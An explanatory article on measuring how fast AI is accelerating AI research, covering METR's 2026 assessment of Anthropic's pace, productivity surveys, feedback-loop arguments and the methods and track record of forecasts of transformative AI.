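The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he used. In one common kind of model, for example, if coding contributes 40% of research output, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

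Kwa assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. This is doubtful, because little of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' data led to new releases. If half the new code were padding, the same calculation would give 1.7. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Staff estimates of their own speed are not much more reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came partly from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole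 company by the same amount.

People also report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work instead of their speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. People may save the most time on tasks that matter little. METR (2026) also thought that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

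*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a precise definition of such a gain. AI makes employees four times more productive if Anthropic would be just as happy to give it up in return for employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the article, a gain of this size is very unlikely.

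In a survey at OpenAI, the median answer was that keeping the best coding agents was worth 30% of a team's computing power. If the alternative was having no agents, a team with agents and 70% of its computing power would get as much research done as a team with no agents and all of it. Cutting computing power by 30% reduces research output by at most 30%, unless the last chips are the most valuable. Agents would therefore multiply research output there by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This rough limit is far below 12, though researchers may not have thought through the trade carefully.

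Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as code. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Rodriguez describes this as work Claude does from end to end under human supervision. If this work took no human time and staff moved to the remaining 74%, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also assists with the other work, or smaller because supervision takes time and the remaining tasks may be the bottleneck. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

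The slope of capability scores is the strongest of these indicators because it measures the results of research rather than people's impressions or the amount of code they write. However, more staff, more computing power or better data can also make the slope steeper, and an acceleration appears only after the research that produced it is finished.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 combines the slope with evidence about its causes. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their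 work.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither tried the unreleased models itself nor asked to. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

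The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dates each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which lets it extend the trend with three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year equalled its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

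| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

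The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the much wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. Again, the problem is that the scale has no natural units. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a result of around two, so the extremes are possible but unusual.

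METR offers two possible explanations for getting a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may look too slow in the data, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 1.4 figure matters for forecasts about AI as a whole. Epoch AI's public index rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, close to its average pace since September 2024. But the index includes only released models, so it would miss an acceleration that has so far appeared only in unreleased ones.

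The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and he thinks such runs bring a one-off jump in ability. If Anthropic used to gain 10 index points a year and gained 19 in the past year, but 5 of those came from a single jump, the remaining 14 points are only 1.4 times the earlier pace. METR is confident that computing power for training did not grow faster than before, but growth at the usual average rate can still come in one large step.

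Ord's objection is a good one if we consider only the scores. Scores from the later unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but they don't rule out both. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

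### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution to the acceleration, and AI multiplies that by 1.67. If the true acceleration is only 1.3-fold, AI's factor is about 1.23.

The timing supports a large role for AI, since the change in slope began around October 2025, by which time Claude could write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Rodriguez quotes another who credits promising discoveries to researchers' ability to "spam 10 ideas at Claude".

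But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but argues that AI explains why the faster pace has lasted. That claim is harder to check than whether AI helps at all, because much of the evidence is secret.

AI mostly assists people at Anthropic and does not yet replace them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no strong evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, so this finding is weak evidence that there are none.

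METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

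The result surprised even some people who expect fast progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It is reasonable to revise such forecasts upwards, but by less than if outsiders could examine the main evidence.

### Redactions and the August risk report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details are commercially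 sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis.

Anthropic's earlier public account is a reason to want independent checks. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was literally correct, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

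Doubling the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of normal progress in one. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend must seem likely to bring greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

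On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. These statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so the determination does little to help outsiders estimate the pace.

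Other companies have published less about their overall pace. OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, High meant that a model helped about as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This describes how much help researchers get, not how much faster research goes. Progress could be much less than twice as fast even if every researcher had such an assistant. Logan Kilpatrick of Google has mentioned early signs of recursive self-improvement there, without giving a number.

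### The case that the loop is too weak

A doubled pace doesn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves ever faster until it is far beyond human ability. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That implies an *r* of about 0.1 to 0.2, if 1 is the break-even point.

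With *d* at 1, each doubling of *A* would let a company do only 7% to 15% more research, while the next gain would require twice as much research. Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find and that companies have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more. He expects AI to advance very quickly compared with other technologies, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

His article appeared in September, before METR's assessment. METR's findings weaken his argument that there are no signs of acceleration, but they don't refute his estimate of the loop's strength. If *r* is 0.2 and *d* is 1, AI would raise the pace by a factor of 1.67 after *A* had doubled 3.7 times. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which amounts to 2.6 doublings of *A* a year, so even this weak loop could produce that boost in about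 17 months. If *r* is 0.1, it would take almost three years.

In both cases, the boost would speed up overall progress only if staff and computing power grew quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. This is consistent with METR's confidence that growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, because computing power could have grown at its usual rate and sustained the old pace while AI and hiring supplied the increase. If staff and computing power stopped growing, progress would slow down even though AI still helped a great deal.

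Spending on AI agents further complicates the comparison. When researchers run many more agents, part of the apparent gain from better AI comes from a larger budget. The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A fair estimate of *e* would therefore have to distinguish gains due to a better model from gains due to running more copies of it.

But Naam's estimate is also uncertain. A forecaster can estimate *d* from how much research past gains required, but the result depends on how they count staff, computing power and progress. Past values of *e* may also be a poor guide if AI begins to do whole projects, because automating the last few tasks can have a much larger effect than automating the first ones, as in the example of the ten-hour job. Under full automation, *H* would no longer depend on hiring people, and extra computing power could run more AI researchers as well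 as more experiments. So a weak loop today is good evidence against a runaway in the next few months, but weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do the research alone.

### Published data that would settle the question

Each quarter, companies could publish the scores of their models, including unreleased ones, on a fixed set of tasks that includes some open-ended work. They could also report staff numbers, computing power for experiments and training, and spending on agents, each as a percentage of its early 2025 level. An outside evaluator could verify the figures. Competitors might still learn something from these totals, but McCandlish's worry about a roadmap applies much less to them than to details of which methods work.

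With these figures, researchers could compare the pace of progress with the staff, computing power and spending on agents behind it. If the pace rose from two to three times its old level while those inputs grew no faster than before, a self-sustaining loop would become much more plausible. If the pace stayed at twice the old level, or rose only with spending, Naam's view would look stronger. Figures from several model generations would be better than figures from one, because a single large training run can look like a change of trend.

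Experiments could separate AI's contribution from hiring and other causes. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Anthropic could extend the wait by a month for randomly chosen teams, then have reviewers who don't know which model each team had compare the results. A month is too short to measure the effect on the next generation of models, and teams might postpone work until they got access, as METR's programmers did. The experiment would still give better evidence of AI's effect than a poll.

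Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Such a rule would also directly limit the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it would slow progress most when the loop was strongest. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle to about nine months, but if AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the wait would extend it to about four. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Any analysis of Anthropic's pace in early 2027 will have to account for that delay to avoid mistaking a deliberate pause for a bottleneck.

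## How forecasts of transformative AI are made

To put a date on transformative AI, a forecaster has to choose a quantity to follow, estimate how fast it is changing, and decide what level of it would count as arrival. Some forecasters use an explicit formula, while survey respondents make these judgments in their heads and may not work through every step, or any of them. The resulting dates range from 2027 to the next century, and much of that spread comes from people forecasting different things.

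### Extending a trend

The simplest method needs only three numbers:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current value)

Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours. If the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings. At METR's January estimate of the pace since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, that would take about 17 months from November 2026, until spring 2028. At the newer rate of 3.6 months per doubling, it would take 20 months, until summer 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 40 months, until early 2030.

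These dates assume that an hour of benchmark work is as hard for AI as an hour of real work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 33-fold gap that Naam finds at OpenAI would add about 18 months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies is only two- or threefold, which would add four to six months. It also estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The same models would then have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on those programming tasks than on typical work inside AI companies, a difference equal to about 20 months of progress.

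A growing gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would add far more time. If the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's own success rates, 2 hours 13 minutes in October, keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. The 80% horizon, at 16 minutes and doubling every 19 months, would reach 2,000 hours in 2047. Neither date is reliable, since both extrapolate many years from seven months of noisy data. But both use data from the same company and the same months, so the 16-year difference comes only from the choice of success rate.

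The formula also doesn't show whether the causes of the trend will continue. Bengio and colleagues say shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, accepts that the current pace can't last forever but sees "really no evidence" that a slowdown will come in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

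### Why the threshold matters as much as the slope

Arguments about trend forecasts are usually about the doubling time. The threshold gets less attention, although it can move the date just as far.

| Threshold | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at 89 days each | Months at 3.6 months each | Months at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 17 | 20 | 40 |
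| Three years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 21 | 26 | 51 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | 32 | 39 | 77 |

At 3.6 months per doubling, changing the threshold from a year to a whole career adds 19 months to the forecast. Keeping the threshold at a year but lengthening the doubling time to seven months adds 20.

The threshold is also harder to check. Researchers can test an estimated doubling time against new models every few months, but nobody can observe which horizon corresponds to transformative AI until it arrives. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require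 from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. By August, the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone.

### Estimating the computing power needed

Before METR published its chart, the most influential forecasts started from computing power. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known one in 2020 as a draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the time, then asked when a developer could afford it.

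Cotra took her reference points, or anchors, from biology. The low anchor was the computation a human brain performs in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. The high anchor was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The other anchors, which used artificial neural networks of roughly the brain's size, fell in between. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median, the year she thought as likely to be too early as too late, was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

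The anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. If affordable computation grows tenfold every two years, misjudging the requirement by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by six years. The projections also contain errors. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated, very imprecisely, that they reduce it sixfold every year. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

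Outsiders can hardly update this method with current models. For an audit published in August 2026, Costa assembled public data on 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. The estimate was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. Forecasting how additional computing power will affect capabilities requires both figures, though plotting a trend against release dates does not.

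### The AI 2027 model and titotal's criticism

*AI 2027* is a story with numerical forecasts in its appendices, according to an interview with one of its writers (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). One appendix describes a simulation of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Each run used values for the current time horizon, the doubling time and the threshold drawn from ranges the writers thought plausible, and included the effect of AI speeding up research along the way. Many runs together gave a probability for each date.

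In somewhat under half the runs of one version, the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve and that it made the forecast insensitive to the data.

The mathematics supports the second complaint. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the infinite series of doublings adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, wherever it starts. This table shows the time to a 2,000-hour horizon from three starting points.

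| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 2.4 minutes | 62 months | 32 months |
| 0.14 seconds | 102 months | 37 months |

On the accelerating curve, cutting today's horizon by a factor of a million delays the result by only 19 months, so a forecast based on that curve depends very little on what AI can do now.

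Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the curve. He argued that a system able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, and that long projects may need few skills beyond those for slightly shorter ones. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right amount. METR's shorter doubling times since then don't show this either, because a single change from slow to fast growth would also produce them.

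The model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he thought the later date looked more accurate.

Events in the AI 2027 story happen earlier than its writers' median forecasts. In a discussion titled *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the writers describes the story's dates as close to most of the team's modes, the dates they considered most likely. Another participant replies that choosing the most likely next event at every step produces a story that finishes too early. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 75% chance of taking four months and a 25% chance of taking 24 months. A story in which every stage takes its most likely length lasts 20 months, but the average project takes 45 months, and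 only 24% of projects avoid every long delay.

### The models of 2026

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its simulation. The new one tracks computing power, human labour and software efficiency as AI takes over first coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The model originally used time horizons to estimate when coding would be automated. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers) as alternatives.

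The uplift method has a simple version. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time required is

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the starting value is very uncertain. METR's trial with programmers suggested an uplift as low as 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030, though METR thought the figure was too low because of who took part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4, which would move the date to September 2027.

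For the revenue method, the group observed that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. One advantage of this method is that revenue figures are eventually audited, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

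The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group says it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs, but admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The August median forecasts for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival before June 2027 and 10% after October 2070. The published numbers also include manual adjustments. For example, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

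### The revision of November 2026

Three months later the group forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, and estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

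| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

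All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Lifland's previous median forecast for the AI researcher was about 2030.

The February date is the weakest of these. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match it leaves a small, unusual set whose later behaviour nobody has checked. When an event happens that a model gave so low a probability, the model may be wrong. The forecasters looked for a fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May pushed the predicted dates later.

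The straight-line extrapolations avoid this problem, and most of them don't include any further acceleration from automation. They make the case for 2027 stronger than it would be with the simulation alone. But the biggest reason for the revision was METR's report, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.23, not 1.7.

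Mowshowitz thinks the direction of the revision is right but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting and asks why they needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

### Expert surveys

Surveys avoid relying on one model by asking many people. The best-known series comes from the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and others how likely it was to be reached within a fixed number of years. The group then fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

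The two questions should produce the same forecast. Someone who answers "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50% should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. In practice, people asked for the probability by a fixed date tend to forecast later arrival. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes of framing can move the median by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by about as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047.

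Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more, although the gap between the two medians narrowed from 104 years to 69 as the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Although the medians are imprecise, the 2023 survey shows that AI researchers thought an early arrival possible, since their average answer gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

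*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median was 2050 for the institute's expert panel and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The definition is demanding because a single occupation in which people keep the lead would delay the date.

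The panel's median year of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. If one person held both beliefs, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and their unconditional median would be later than 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's models and METR's report on Anthropic. It could expect automated AI research within a few years and still choose 2050 without contradiction if it thought law or management would take much longer.

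### Crowd forecasts

Anyone can forecast a question on the website Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time. The site combines the forecasts, and a written rule determines what counts as a correct outcome. A July 2026 copy of its question list gives August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a stricter question that includes a robotics task, with about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that include robotics.

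Crowd forecasts are more current than surveys because people constantly revise them. The written rule specifies what people are predicting, but a system could pass every test on the list without changing the economy, or transform the economy and fail at assembling a model car. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes prediction markets and Metaculus because they cover few questions and people exploit the details of the rules.

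It also reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. That makes good forecasts cheaper, but predicting next month's election is a poor test of skill at predicting AGI. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen to the economy if one party wins. Forecasts of AGI are often conditional, because they depend on whether companies and governments slow development. Forecasts more than a few years ahead are also hard to test, whether people or AI make them, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

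### Christiano's personal estimate

Some of the most widely reported forecasts don't come from any formal method. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano argues partly by analogy. According to BetaKit, he thinks AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that something similar could happen in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and that shortages of computing power hold it back more. These are serious differences, because a computer can check a proof almost at once, while testing a new training method may take weeks on scarce chips.

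Christiano also told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes this sound more exact than it was. Christiano says in his November lectures (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports a number for takeover, and that any figure is someone's subjective opinion. The same is probably true of the one-in-three figure. An informed judgment can take account of evidence that no formula includes, but other people can't rerun it with different inputs.

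### Forecast dates in late 2026

| Source | Time of forecast | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
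| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
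| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they refer to different events. Some are also conditional. In August the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, while Metaculus forecasters predict when something will actually happen. If governments imposed a two-year pause tomorrow, that should change the Metaculus date but not the AI Futures date.

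Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could work on its own successors, and the AI Futures Project expects much broader abilities to follow quickly. Someone who accepts that date but doesn't expect AI to handle desk work in general until 2050 needs a reason why getting from one to the other would take more than 20 years.

### What the audits find missing

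Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing why the data couldn't support the forecast. Besides the missing figures for computing power, the measures themselves change. For seven models with time horizons on both the old and new versions of METR's test, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That difference alone could shorten a doubling time of seven months to less than six. With only seven models, the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero. Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 models tested on both versions to reliably detect a 10% change in slope.

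He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample (73%) came from METR's programme. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and computing models is a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods differ, but many of the people using them look at the same chart. If METR's tasks exaggerate progress, several forecasts will be too early at once.

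Sarma and colleagues list several things that are still missing, including independent checks of influential models, tests that stay useful for longer, and forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Without enough forecasts of that last kind, nobody can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. They recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures and agree in advance on which events would make them reconsider the futures with slower AI progress. One example is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own index put AI's share at 26% in August.

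Another trigger is AI independently completing software projects that would take a person several weeks. METR's 50% horizon would reach three working weeks in about six months if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. Redwood Research's estimate implies that the best models have already passed that point on programs that are easy to check. A government that wants to use this trigger would have to decide now which kind of project counts.

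## How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to check a forecast of superintelligence in 2028, but the dates of many smaller predictions about AI have passed. Public predictions from the field's first decades put human-level AI too early. In recent years, though, most forecasters have expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a question that someone can later answer with yes or no, a date and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

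Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, so she can expect a worse 0.30. Statisticians call a score proper when forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

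*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for a year of Metaculus forecasts about AI, counting only questions with known answers. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50% would score 0.25. But averages are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If ten events each have a 70% chance, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen, so a poor result on ten questions may be bad luck. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella.

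Many claims about AI can't be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". This sets no deadline, so the claim can never be proved wrong. The institute asked its panel a similar question that can be scored, which was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032.

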